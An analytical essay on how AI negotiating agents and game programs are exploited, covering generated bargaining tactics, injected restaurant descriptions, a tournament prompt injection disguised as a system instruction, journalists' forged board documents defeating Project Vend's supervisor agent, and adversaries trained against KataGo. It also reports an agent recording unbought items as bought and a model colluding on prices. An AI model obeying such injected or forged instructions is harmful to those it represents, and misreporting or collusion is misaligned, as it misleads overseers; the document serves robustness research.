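Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, report that language models asked directly for hostile bargaining tactics produce textbook ones, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. To get more variety, the researchers gave a model a Wikipedia article and a description of the market, and had it write about twelve tactics based on the article. Doing this with 2,500 articles produced about 30,000 tactics.

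Some of the articles were about bargaining or psychology, and others were about Soviet history or ancient trade routes. The model used an article on activation functions, the formulas that determine an artificial neuron's output, to invent a buyer who claims that its payment software has hit a mathematical ceiling of $3 per item. It used an article on Aboriginal Australians, which describes how rising seas cut people off from the mainland, to invent a buyer who warns the seller that the water is rising around "Zero Cash Island".

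In the market, one seller and one buyer bargain for five turns through tool calls. The seller owns ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to it. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8, so both gain at any price between $4 and $8. The buyer is always GPT-5 (version 5.1, according to a note in the post), with one of the tactics in its prompt. Huang and colleagues count a loss whenever the seller accepts less than $4 per bean.

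In 1,000 conversations between two copies of GPT-5 without any tactics, every deal was profitable for both sides. Huang and colleagues found that with the tactics, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%. Qwen3-4B gave up nearly everything it had in some of its loss-making deals.

The tactics probably caused GPT-5's losses. If it had lost money in 0.5% of ordinary conversations too, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a loss would be 0.7%. The post gives no results for the other two sellers against an ordinary buyer. A small model may sell below cost even without these tactics, as the larger GPT-4.1 sometimes did in the negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues ran.

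The buyer's budget may also explain some of Qwen3-4B's losses. The buyer has $30, which is at most $3 each for all ten beans, so a seller that sells them all loses at least $10 whatever the buyer says. A buyer who says it cannot pay more than $3 per bean for all ten is telling the truth. The seller can profit only by selling fewer beans. Selling six for $30, for example, would gain the seller $6 and the buyer $18. GPT-5 found such deals when nobody was trying to confuse it, but Qwen3-4B may not have.

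### What a loss rate leaves out

The 0.5% is an average over many tactics, so a few of them could still work every time. If a researcher tries 1,000 tactics, each might have a 0.5% chance of causing a loss, or five might always work while the other 995 never do. In the first case, an attacker who has seen all the results gains nothing from them, because no tactic is better than another. In the second, the attacker can pick one of the five and win every time.

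Replaying the winning tactics against the same seller would show which case is closer to the truth. Huang and colleagues report thousands of conversations but no such replay. With 30,000 tactics in the pool, most can have been tried at most once or twice against each seller, and one win is weak evidence of how often a tactic works.

Replaying the winners would also turn the pool into at least the first round of an adaptive attack. Wang and colleagues' search has far fewer candidates, but the later ones build on what has already worked against that seller. A large pool without this selection covers a wider range of tactics but doesn't build on the successful ones. The two methods would combine well, because a search that starts from an ordinary buyer's prompt may never reach an idea as remote as activation functions.

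Counting only losses also misses some of the damage. The buyer that Wang and colleagues optimized against GPT-5.2 took most of the surplus in the H100 trade without pushing the average price below cost. The seller in the coffee market could have accepted $4.10 repeatedly and still recorded no losses. Huang and colleagues plotted both sides' gains for every conversation, so their data would allow a fuller comparison than the published rates.

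### Why strange tactics might work

Huang and colleagues think the models' training explains why these tactics succeeded. They observed that the models coped well with familiar tactics by keeping to their price, making a counteroffer, or identifying the tactic in their private reasoning.

According to this hypothesis, models learn to resist manipulation that works on people. They train on text that people wrote and on human ratings of what looks threatening, and the people who test them try attacks they can imagine. Claims that few people would believe seldom come up in training or testing. When a buyer makes such a claim, the model has no learned response and goes along with it because it was trained to be helpful.

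The hypothesis fits what happened to MetaSecAlign and Gemini 2.5, where training on known attacks protected the models much less against new ones. But the coffee experiment doesn't isolate the effect of strangeness. Huang and colleagues describe how the models handled familiar tactics without giving a loss rate, so we can't tell how much worse the models did against strange ones. A controlled test would give the buyer equally long and aggressive instructions in both conditions and vary only how odd the story is.

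Familiar and strange tactics are also hard to tell apart. One successful tactic cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that supposedly limits the price to $2 per bean, which is an appeal to authority with a silly name. The forged compliance notices in Wang and colleagues' study also appealed to authority, but they were not whimsical. Perhaps models resist the textbook form of this appeal but give in to a version that fits the transaction, whether or not it is strange.

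It is therefore hard to say how large the pool is, and its thirty thousand tactics may come down to a few dozen ways of influencing a seller. Huang and colleagues measured its variety by how much wording the conversations shared. The score fell from 0.85 without tactics to 0.47 with them, and lower scores mean less repetition. However, buyers can make the same request in entirely different words. A buyer who rescues the seller from a flood and a buyer who negotiates the release of hostage coffee beans can both be asking the seller to accept a low price because of an emergency.

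People who write prompt rules can still learn from Huang and colleagues' argument that a rule such as "reject suspicious requests" protects only against tactics its author can imagine. The invented seller's rule against pressure failed against a polite buyer for this reason.

### A habit that handwritten attacks did not test

Several of the same researchers had worked on an earlier study, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which used only a few handwritten attacks. It simulated a market in which AI assistants place customers' orders with AI agents representing restaurants or contractors. In one experiment, a business tried to attract orders by putting manipulative text in its public description.

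The researchers wrote five versions of this text and compared them with an honest description. One claimed false credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin guide, a second claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The last two were prompt injections. The milder one was disguised as a system instruction to always choose this restaurant, and the stronger one as an emergency alert that competitors were closed or under criminal investigation.

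The attacks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the stronger injection got the manipulative restaurant an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments from Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models did much worse, and the injections often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business.

Bansal and colleagues also tested how the order in which offers arrived affected the assistants' choices. All the models strongly favored the first offer, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, and in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time. A business could exploit this by answering quickly with a mediocre offer, without lying or hiding an instruction in its description. A company that saw only the earlier results might reasonably choose Sonnet 4.5 as the hardest assistant to exploit.

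The manipulation test could not have revealed this habit, because all five texts were meant to influence the assistant through their claims, and none depended on when an offer arrived. Adding a hundred more texts with false credentials would not have changed that. Bansal and colleagues found the habit because they suspected it and designed a separate experiment to test for it. A search that rewarded businesses for orders and let them choose when to reply might have found it even if no one had suspected it.

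Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their markets were static, meaning neither the agents nor the environment learned from earlier transactions. They propose adding repeated interaction and coordinated attacks.

The two studies don't directly show that a wide pool breaks models that resist handwritten attacks, because Sonnet 4.5 was not one of the sellers in the coffee market. Gemini 2.5 Flash took part in both studies, and it had the lowest loss rate against the generated tactics even though it had given in to a handwritten injection in the restaurant market. Choosing a restaurant and setting a price are different tasks, so the results can't be ranked on one scale. Still, a pool's average can look harmless when a single attack would do real damage.

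### Adversarial opponents in a follow-up benchmark

In their post, Huang and colleagues promised a way to measure whether agents can resist such tactics. Some of the adversarial opponents in Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* use generated tactics. In one of the benchmark's two tasks, the agent buys a product for its user. In the other, it manages the user's calendar and agrees on a meeting time with someone whose preferences are exactly opposed to the user's.

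The opponent is always Gemini 3 Flash, for the same reason that Liu and colleagues kept their seller constant. The main score is the share of the available value that the agent secures for its user. It is 1 for the best feasible outcome and 0 for the worst, which in the buying task means paying the highest price the user would accept. A second score compares each of the agent's steps with the step given by a simple rule for competent bargaining, to separate skill from luck.

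Even against ordinary opponents, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash obtained on average little or none of the available surplus when buying, though they nearly always reached a deal. Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 in the buying task and 0.21 in the calendar task, but barely affected GPT-4.1's.

GPT-5.4 had done much better against Liu and colleagues' ordinary seller, where it earned about 40% of the surplus. Differences in the games' rules, as well as in the opposing model, may explain part of the gap. In Liu and colleagues' game, the buyer spoke first and made the final offer, whereas in Microsoft's the seller opens, always with a price above the buyer's limit. A score against one fixed opponent can therefore be a poor guide to the score against another, even when neither opponent uses unusual tactics.

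In the adversarial tests, some opponents used strategies the researchers had designed, and others used generated ones. In the calendar task, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash seldom refused to deal with these opponents and agreed to substantially worse times than before. In the buying task, the agents refused more often, and when they did bargain, they got about as little as they had from ordinary sellers.

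That last result is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. The agents already scored close to zero, and a purchase above the user's limit also scores zero, so the score can't show whether the adversarial sellers pushed buyers into deals worse than no deal. Measuring surplus in dollars would have shown this. Scores on the calendar task had more room to fall, which may be one reason the damage is visible there.

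Microsoft describes the adversarial results for both kinds of opponent together, without saying which did more harm. Both kinds came from a pool rather than from a search against the agent under test. The defensive prompt told agents to work harder for their users in general and didn't name particular tactics, so its benefits are less likely to depend on the tested opponents than those of rules drawn from an attacker's own transcripts.

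### A prompt injection in a bargaining tournament

A tournament gets its variety from its entrants, who have different ideas and a reason to win. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people to write prompts for bargaining agents. Every agent bargained with every other in a round robin. The agents all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and differed only in their prompts. The study's first version covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the one published in 2026 covers more than 180,000.

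Participants could practice beforehand by trying out prompts in a simulated sale of a used lamp, and later also in a rental negotiation. The final round included a purchase, a rental contract and a job offer. The organizers scored agents on the value they obtained, the value both sides gained together, the other side's impression of the negotiation, and speed.

Inject+Voss obtained more value for itself than any other agent. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), it opened with a message disguised as a system instruction. It asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. Whenever the other agent later offered less than it had revealed it could accept, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" The question comes from Chris Voss, who writes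 about negotiation.

The organizers kept the agent, Inject+Voss, in the results. Its creator, Pungas, writes in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'* that he won first place for most value claimed. However, the overall ranking also took into account how the other side felt, which the opposing agents rated on a standard questionnaire. Inject+Voss came in the bottom 4% on this measure, which lowered its final position. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the agent as evidence that AI bargaining needs its own theory and better safeguards against injection.

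Counting the other side's impression makes sense for a company that wants to keep its suppliers, but it distracts from measuring how well agents resist exploitation. A buyer who meets each seller once loses nothing if the seller is dissatisfied afterwards, so an attacker would look only at the value obtained, and Inject+Voss ranked first on that measure.

Inject+Voss was only partly a fresh opponent, because it had been adapted to GPT-4o-mini, the model every agent ran on, though not to any one rival's instructions. Pungas developed his prompt by trial and error in the competition's practice environment, and a trick that made the model reveal its limits there had a good chance of working on most of the field.

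Pungas also describes tactics he tried on other participants' agents. Claiming that an agent had already offered a better price did not work, but saying he had lost the paper with the agent's offers and asking for a reminder often did. He also made his terms gradually worse while adding absurd gifts, such as bags of chips or wedding invitations, which kept the agent talking until it reached its minimum. This resembles the tactics from Wikipedia, though Pungas thought of it without any articles. Human testers may be better at imagining strange attacks than Huang and colleagues' hypothesis suggests, at least when there is a prize.

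The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, limits and priorities before bargaining. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, its prompt also contained safeguards to keep other agents from accessing this preparation. NegoMate reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value obtained.

These figures hardly show whether the safeguards worked. In the version of the tournament with about 200 negotiations per agent, an agent could have given up everything in its one meeting with Inject+Voss and lost only about half a percent of its average. The attack was much easier to see in Inject+Voss's own score, because that agent met every rival. Listing each agent's worst result alongside its average would reveal much more about robustness.

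The mix of opponents also affected which styles did well. The organizers scored each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and found that warmer agents closed more deals but, in negotiations over several issues, tended to get less of the value when they reached a deal. One ruthless agent, called "The Art of the Deal", did badly because others walked away from it, as all agents had been explicitly told they could. Jared Curhan, one of the organizers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will stay however badly it is treated. A ruthless agent might have won if most of its opponents had been in that position.

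The opponents can also be people. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used cases from an MBA negotiation course and reports that GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had trained for a semester. These students are more capable opponents than an AI set up with a one-paragraph prompt. But they had learned to negotiate in general, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5 would do against someone who had spent the semester practicing on it.

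### How rankings change with the field

To keep luck from deciding the tournament, Vaccaro and colleagues used results from a preliminary round to simulate 1,000 competitions at each of several sizes. They found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough for the same prompt to win at least 95% of the time. This makes the ranking reliable for that set of entrants, but it doesn't show what would happen if the losers could copy the winner or if later entrants prepared for the tactics used in this tournament.

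*Evaluating Practical Negotiating Agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) analyzed the 2011 edition of an older contest, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, in which programs from university teams negotiate against one another. It compared the agents' average scores and also examined which strategies would survive if teams could switch to whatever scored better against the current field. The two methods ranked the agents differently, and the strategies that held up best across different opponents were not necessarily the ones that won.

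An invented example shows how this can happen. Three kinds of agent divide a surplus of 40. Soft agents aim for an even split but will accept 5 if pressed. Firm agents also aim for an even split and refuse anything less. Greedy agents demand 35 and never give in. Let $u(t,s)$ be what an agent of kind $t$ earns from one of kind $s$. If everyone uses $s$, the most that one agent could gain by switching to another kind in the pool $P$ is

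$$r_P(s) = \max_{t \in P} u(t,s) - u(s,s).$$

Game theorists call this the regret of $s$ within the pool.

| Agent | Earns from Soft | Earns from Firm | Earns from Greedy | Average | Regret if all use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 20 | 20 | 5 | 15.0 | 15 |
| Firm | 20 | 20 | 0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Greedy | 35 | 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 5 |

Soft earns the most on average, but it has the highest regret. In a market where everyone is Soft, a Greedy agent earns 35 instead of 20, so others will copy it and Soft's average will fall. Firm comes second and has no regret, because nobody in the pool gains by treating it differently. But a Firm agent earns nothing when it meets a Greedy one, while a Soft agent would have earned 5. Refusing is worthwhile if it discourages opponents from becoming Greedy, which can only happen if they adapt.

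Without the Greedy agent, Soft and Firm would both have averaged 20 with no regret. The test would have shown no difference between them, however many Soft and Firm agents took part.

Language models can play the same kind of game. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had models divide a set of items that each side valued differently. They treated each model as a strategy, estimated what the models earn from one another, and found the equilibria of the resulting game. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by switching to another model in the pool. An equilibrium is more informative to a company than a model's average earnings because it accounts for the other side's ability to choose its negotiator too.

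However, the calculation covers only the strategies in the pool. Regret over all possible strategies can be higher but never lower, just as poker researchers' computable opponents give only a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose a fourth agent enters the invented tournament with a forged notice about how to calculate an even split, and Firm agents believe it and accept 2. The new agent earns 38 from them, and Firm's regret rises from 0 to 18. Firm had the same weakness throughout the original tournament, but it didn't show because no opponent tried a forgery.

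## A shop run by a language model, strengthened and then talked into losses

In 2025 a journalist used a forged board document to get an AI agent running a real office shop to give away its stock. The small shop was part of Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and the AI safety testing company Andon Labs. The agent, a language model, chose the stock, set the prices and bargained with customers on the workplace chat program Slack, while people did the physical work. Anthropic changed the agent, reported better results and then let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try to break it. The journalists tested both the old and new versions, and press accounts tend to conflate them.

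| When | Where | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025, about a month | Anthropic's San Francisco office | One agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money |
| Mid to late 2025 | Anthropic's offices in three cities | Claude Sonnet 4, later 4.5, with better tools and a supervising agent | Few loss-making weeks by December |
| Late 2025, three weeks | Wall Street Journal newsroom | The first version, then the strengthened one | Both gave away goods |
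| By June 2026 | Fortune magazine | A later agent | Refused forbidden goods, lost track of orders |

### The first shop

The first agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025), customers talked it into handing out discount codes, and others then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without looking up the cost.

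Some of Claudius's mistakes had nothing to do with manipulation. When a customer offered $100 for a soft drink six-pack that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

Corrections didn't last either. After an employee questioned the point of a staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

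Andon Labs had previously tested models in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which other language models played the suppliers. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, discussed both projects in *Autonomous Organizations*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Petersson said they had not told the simulated suppliers to be hostile. Backlund called the customer chat by far the biggest difference in the real shop, partly because so many people used it to try to trick the agent.

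Backlund recalled that Claudius usually resisted tricks of one or two messages but gave in every time somebody built up a story over ten or more messages. Many bargaining tests leave little room for such a story. The H100 game ends after ten turns in total, and Liu and colleagues capped negotiations at six rounds.

### The changes and the improvement

For the second phase, Anthropic moved the shop to newer models and gave Claudius a customer database and a web browser. Claudius could also always see what each item had cost and could collect payment before placing an order. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) lists this check among the most effective changes.

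Anthropic also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, to set sales targets and limit discounts. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic notes that both cost the shop all the revenue from a sale. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Seymour.

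Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 in one of the company's shops offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer asked for the same deal a thousand times over, or $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs counts this as a loss of $49,000. The agent later canceled orders from the promotion after someone asked whether it was financially viable.

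A minimum price in ordinary code would have blocked the losing deals in the ultimatum game but not this one, because the agent could have given the goods away as credit without changing any price. To protect the shop, the limit would also have to cover credits and refunds.

By December 2025, according to Anthropic, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and The Decoder reported that the kiosk was profitable. In late August, Andon Labs had written that none of its agents at seven machines had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff. Much of the improvement therefore probably came in the autumn.

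Anthropic reports that Claudius became much better at good-faith business but remained easy for the more adversarial employees to manipulate. The company had added no new guardrails or classifiers against jailbreaks. Better prompts did reduce unwise discounts, but employees had also grown tired of asking for them and moved on to other tricks. One employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the supervising agent. Claudius then confused the naming vote with an election and announced that an employee had become chief executive.

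The agent's average result therefore rose partly because its customers bargained less. Its profits were real, but this makes them weaker evidence of robustness.

### The newsroom trial

Anthropic turned to the Wall Street Journal because its own staff were losing interest in attacking the shop. It lent the newspaper a vending machine, and technology columnist Joanna Stern led the trial, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). Wilkins's *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* reports that the shop started with $1,000, and that people approved its orders at first but later let it spend up to $80 at a time on its own.

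At first Claudius was firm, telling one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then about 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. The investigative reporter Katherine Long persuaded the agent, over some 140 messages, to make everything free for two hours as an economic experiment. A colleague convinced it that charging for goods at any time broke the newspaper's rules, and prices soon dropped to zero. Others got it to order wine, a live fish and the PlayStation. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so a person presumably approved that order, which a company protecting its money would have rejected.

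These losses seem to have happened under the older version. Dexerto's *Anthropic’s AI vending machine turns communist and gives everything for free* (2025) places the fish, the PlayStation and a deficit of more than $1,000 before the newer model and Seymour arrived. Wilkins introduces both agents at the start and reports a single debt of about $1,000 at the end. Dexerto's order of events fits better with Anthropic's statement that the journalists tested the setups from both phases.

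The size of the loss is also uncertain. A shop that starts with $1,000 and ends $1,000 in debt has lost $2,000, but the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an entry in an incident database, reports losses of over $1,000. The OECD labels the entry's summary AI-generated, so it adds little to the press reports. None of these accounts gives a separate figure for the strengthened version.

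They do describe how its safeguard failed. Seymour stopped the free promotion and waited for sales to resume. Long then presented forged documents saying that the board had suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Seymour resisted for a while but gave in, and everything was free again. Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's red team (its in-house attackers), still called the outcome "enormous progress".

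### How the journalists adapted

The journalists read the agent's replies and tried something else when a request failed, rather than following a script, much as the contestants did in the prompt-injection competition that Nasr and colleagues describe. The journalists also shared a channel, so one person's success could show the others what to try next. The customer who asked for $50,000 of credit had likewise built on an offer made to someone else.

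The forged documents are the clearest sign of adaptation. Arguments about experiments and company rules had been enough to persuade the first version, which had no supervisor. After Seymour blocked the free promotion, Long used the forged documents to attack its authority to do so. Writing them required knowing that there was a supervisor and roughly what it controlled.

If Anthropic had instead given the second version a fixed test, replaying the messages that had beaten the first, Seymour might have shut down each promotion and the supervised shop would have looked safe.

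Human attackers also search under different conditions from a program. Wang and colleagues' search started each conversation afresh, so the agent couldn't remember failed attempts. Claudius kept notes and remembered customers, which could in principle have helped it recognize a persistent one. In the newsroom, however, the extended history gave Long time to build her story. Her success also affected more sales, because a shop has one price list. Her argument made the goods free for all 70 colleagues, whereas a buyer who talks an agent down in the H100 game gets one cheap rental.

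Her 140 messages are few compared with the number of manipulative messages a business with thousands of customers could receive. The arguments also suited their setting, since newsrooms have policies and companies have boards, so they didn't need to be strange like the tactics that Huang and colleagues generated from Wikipedia.

### Limits of the evidence

During Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, prompts, tools and staffing and opened shops in new cities, and it acknowledges that the phases weren't cleanly separated. It didn't run the old agent alongside the new one with the same customers, so we can't tell from the profits which change helped, and the supervisor may have made things worse.

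The newsroom test came closer to a comparison, since the same journalists tried both versions. But they had practiced on the old version before trying the strengthened one, and the accounts don't report how many attempts each withstood. The strengthened version may have been much harder to break. To find out, Anthropic would have needed a separate group of journalists for each version and a count of the messages each group sent before the shop started losing money.

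The trial also invited misbehavior. The journalists risked nothing by forging a board document to get free goods, while a customer who did the same to a real shop would risk prosecution. Andon Labs reports that at most of its machines, people tried to fool the agent several times a day, and it concedes that testing at AI and technology companies may be somewhat less realistic. Petersson, one of its founders, thought the simulation was a better guide to what would happen if customers didn't know a language model ran the machine. His cofounder Backlund replied that people would mess with any agent they could chat with.

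The invitation matters a great deal for forecasting ordinary losses, because those depend on how many customers try to cheat, but it matters less for the worst case. If even one group gets the stock for free, that shows the agent can be talked down that far, whatever the group's reasons for trying. The shop also had real goods and a real, if small, budget, which rules out the objection that the agent gave in only because nothing was at stake.

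### What Anthropic concluded, and the agents that followed

Anthropic attributes many of the failures to training its models to be helpful, and writes that the models made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs saw the same tendency and found that staff or a well-meaning customer could counteract it by reminding the agent of its profit goal. This helps only while someone is there to give the reminder.

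The second report recommends procedures and a clear division of roles, and warns that guardrails must be general enough to cover unexpected behavior without making the agent less economically useful. In the first report, Anthropic had suggested reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions. If the practice customers never changed during this training, it could lead to the problem Lewis and colleagues found in 2017, when their trained agent did better against its practice partner but no better against people.

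In 2026 about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tested a later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that it refused to get firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor had Claude produce a letter on hotel stationery that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected that too. However, dozens of simultaneous requests overloaded it. It lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event.

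The rejected letter is an encouraging but narrow result. Even the first Claudius refused orders for sensitive items in the same month that it gave away a tungsten cube. Refusing forbidden goods is a different skill from holding a price. One letter is also a much weaker attack than 140 messages followed by a forgery aimed at the supervisor.

Newer models have also done well in simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three models ran competing machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, so its rivals faced some double-dealing, though from a competitor rather than from customers who spent weeks trying to persuade them.

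Petersson told Fortune that the machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it had become a bit boring. By his dates, that was around the end of 2025, close to when the journalists got the same kind of agent to give away its stock. Both accounts can be true because the journalists had just started haggling at a time when Anthropic's employees had mostly stopped.

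## Go and poker programs that beat their peers and lost to trained adversaries

Go and poker researchers can run the controlled comparisons that Anthropic did not run in its shop. They can freeze a program, play thousands of games against it, and train or calculate an opponent specifically to beat it. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, lost most of its games to such opponents. Two poker programs that nearly tied the winner of a 2016 competition lost more to opponents of this kind than if they had folded every hand.

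In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and remove any group of the opponent's stones they surround. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest freely available program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches through possible replies. Researchers measure this search in visits per move, and more visits mean stronger play.

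### How an adversary learned to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo. (They are not the group that designed the H100 game.) The opponent started with no knowledge of Go and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attack is gray-box because it needs to query that network about any position but doesn't need its weights.

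An adversary that loses every game learns slowly, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved on to later versions and then increased KataGo's search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the latest KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 processor), or 0.13% of what KataGo's training took. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early and then passing as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules.

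The researchers then added a hard-coded rule that lets KataGo pass only when passing can no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games in a retest. A developer who tested only against that adversary would have reported a perfect defense. However, the researchers trained a new adversary against the defended program, and it won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the new adversary still won 95.7% of games.

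This second adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's network usually estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack took 2,223 GPU-days, about a hundred times as much as the passing trick, so the rule removed an attack that took far less compute. But the ring attack also wins 97.3% of games against KataGo without the rule at 4,096 visits. The weakness was already there when the first adversary was winning by passing, but the search for an attack hadn't found it because passing was enough to win.

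Human amateurs beat both adversaries easily. KataGo beats professionals, the ring adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the ring adversary, so no single scale of playing strength can rank them all. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues know of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before.

People could use the ring attack without a private copy of the program to practice on, although the attacker needed one to discover it. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. The adversary itself did less well against two other strong programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

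### Three defenses and the attackers trained against them

From December 2022, the KataGo team began 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023 the old adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it even without search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against hardened versions of KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

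In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two later versions of KataGo that used this defense and also tested two defenses of their own.

For one of them, they alternated between training the program and training the adversary for nine rounds, much as Cheng and colleagues had done with their negotiation agent. In each round, the program trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary. It played 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. The adversary then trained against the improved program.

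The other defense was a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyzes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods, and its developer had suggested that this was why the program misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

All three defenses did well against old attacks. The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original ring adversary. The program trained over nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained on. The transformer program, using 512 visits, lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary.

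The table shows the results for attackers trained specifically against each program. The last column gives the total computing used to create the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the total used to create the program.

| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
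| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
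| Nine rounds, separate new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits, so every KataGo result in the table comes from a program playing above human level. They judge that the transformer program, at 32,768 visits, plays at the level of top humans.

### How much the defenses helped

The defenses made the program harder to beat, even for attackers trained afterwards. At 4,096 visits, the best attacker's win rate fell from 97% against the undefended program to between 47% and 75% against the defended ones. The win rate against KataGo rose from 47% to 65% and then 75% as its training on ring positions continued, but these figures come from different attackers, so it's unclear whether KataGo became easier to exploit or the attacks got better.

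Win rates also depend on the amount of search. The separate new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and longer training did not help. The nine rounds would therefore look nearly useless in a test at 512 visits alone, but successful in a test of only this adversary at 4,096, even though the last adversary still won 59% of games at that setting.

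The separate new adversary took 1,401 GPU-days to train, about a fifth of the 6,615 used to harden the nine-round program it beat. That is only 5% of the program's full 28,296 GPU-days, but the smaller figure is misleading because 21,681 of those went into the original KataGo, before anyone tried to harden it. The transformer program had only 563 GPU-days of training, far less than its attacker had, so that result doesn't show that an attack on a transformer would take little computing.

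Tseng and colleagues define a program's training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. Any successful attack gives only an upper limit on this amount, because someone may find an attack that takes less compute to train.

The researchers found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them. A developer who hardens a system only against a list of known attacks therefore skips the step that takes the most computing.

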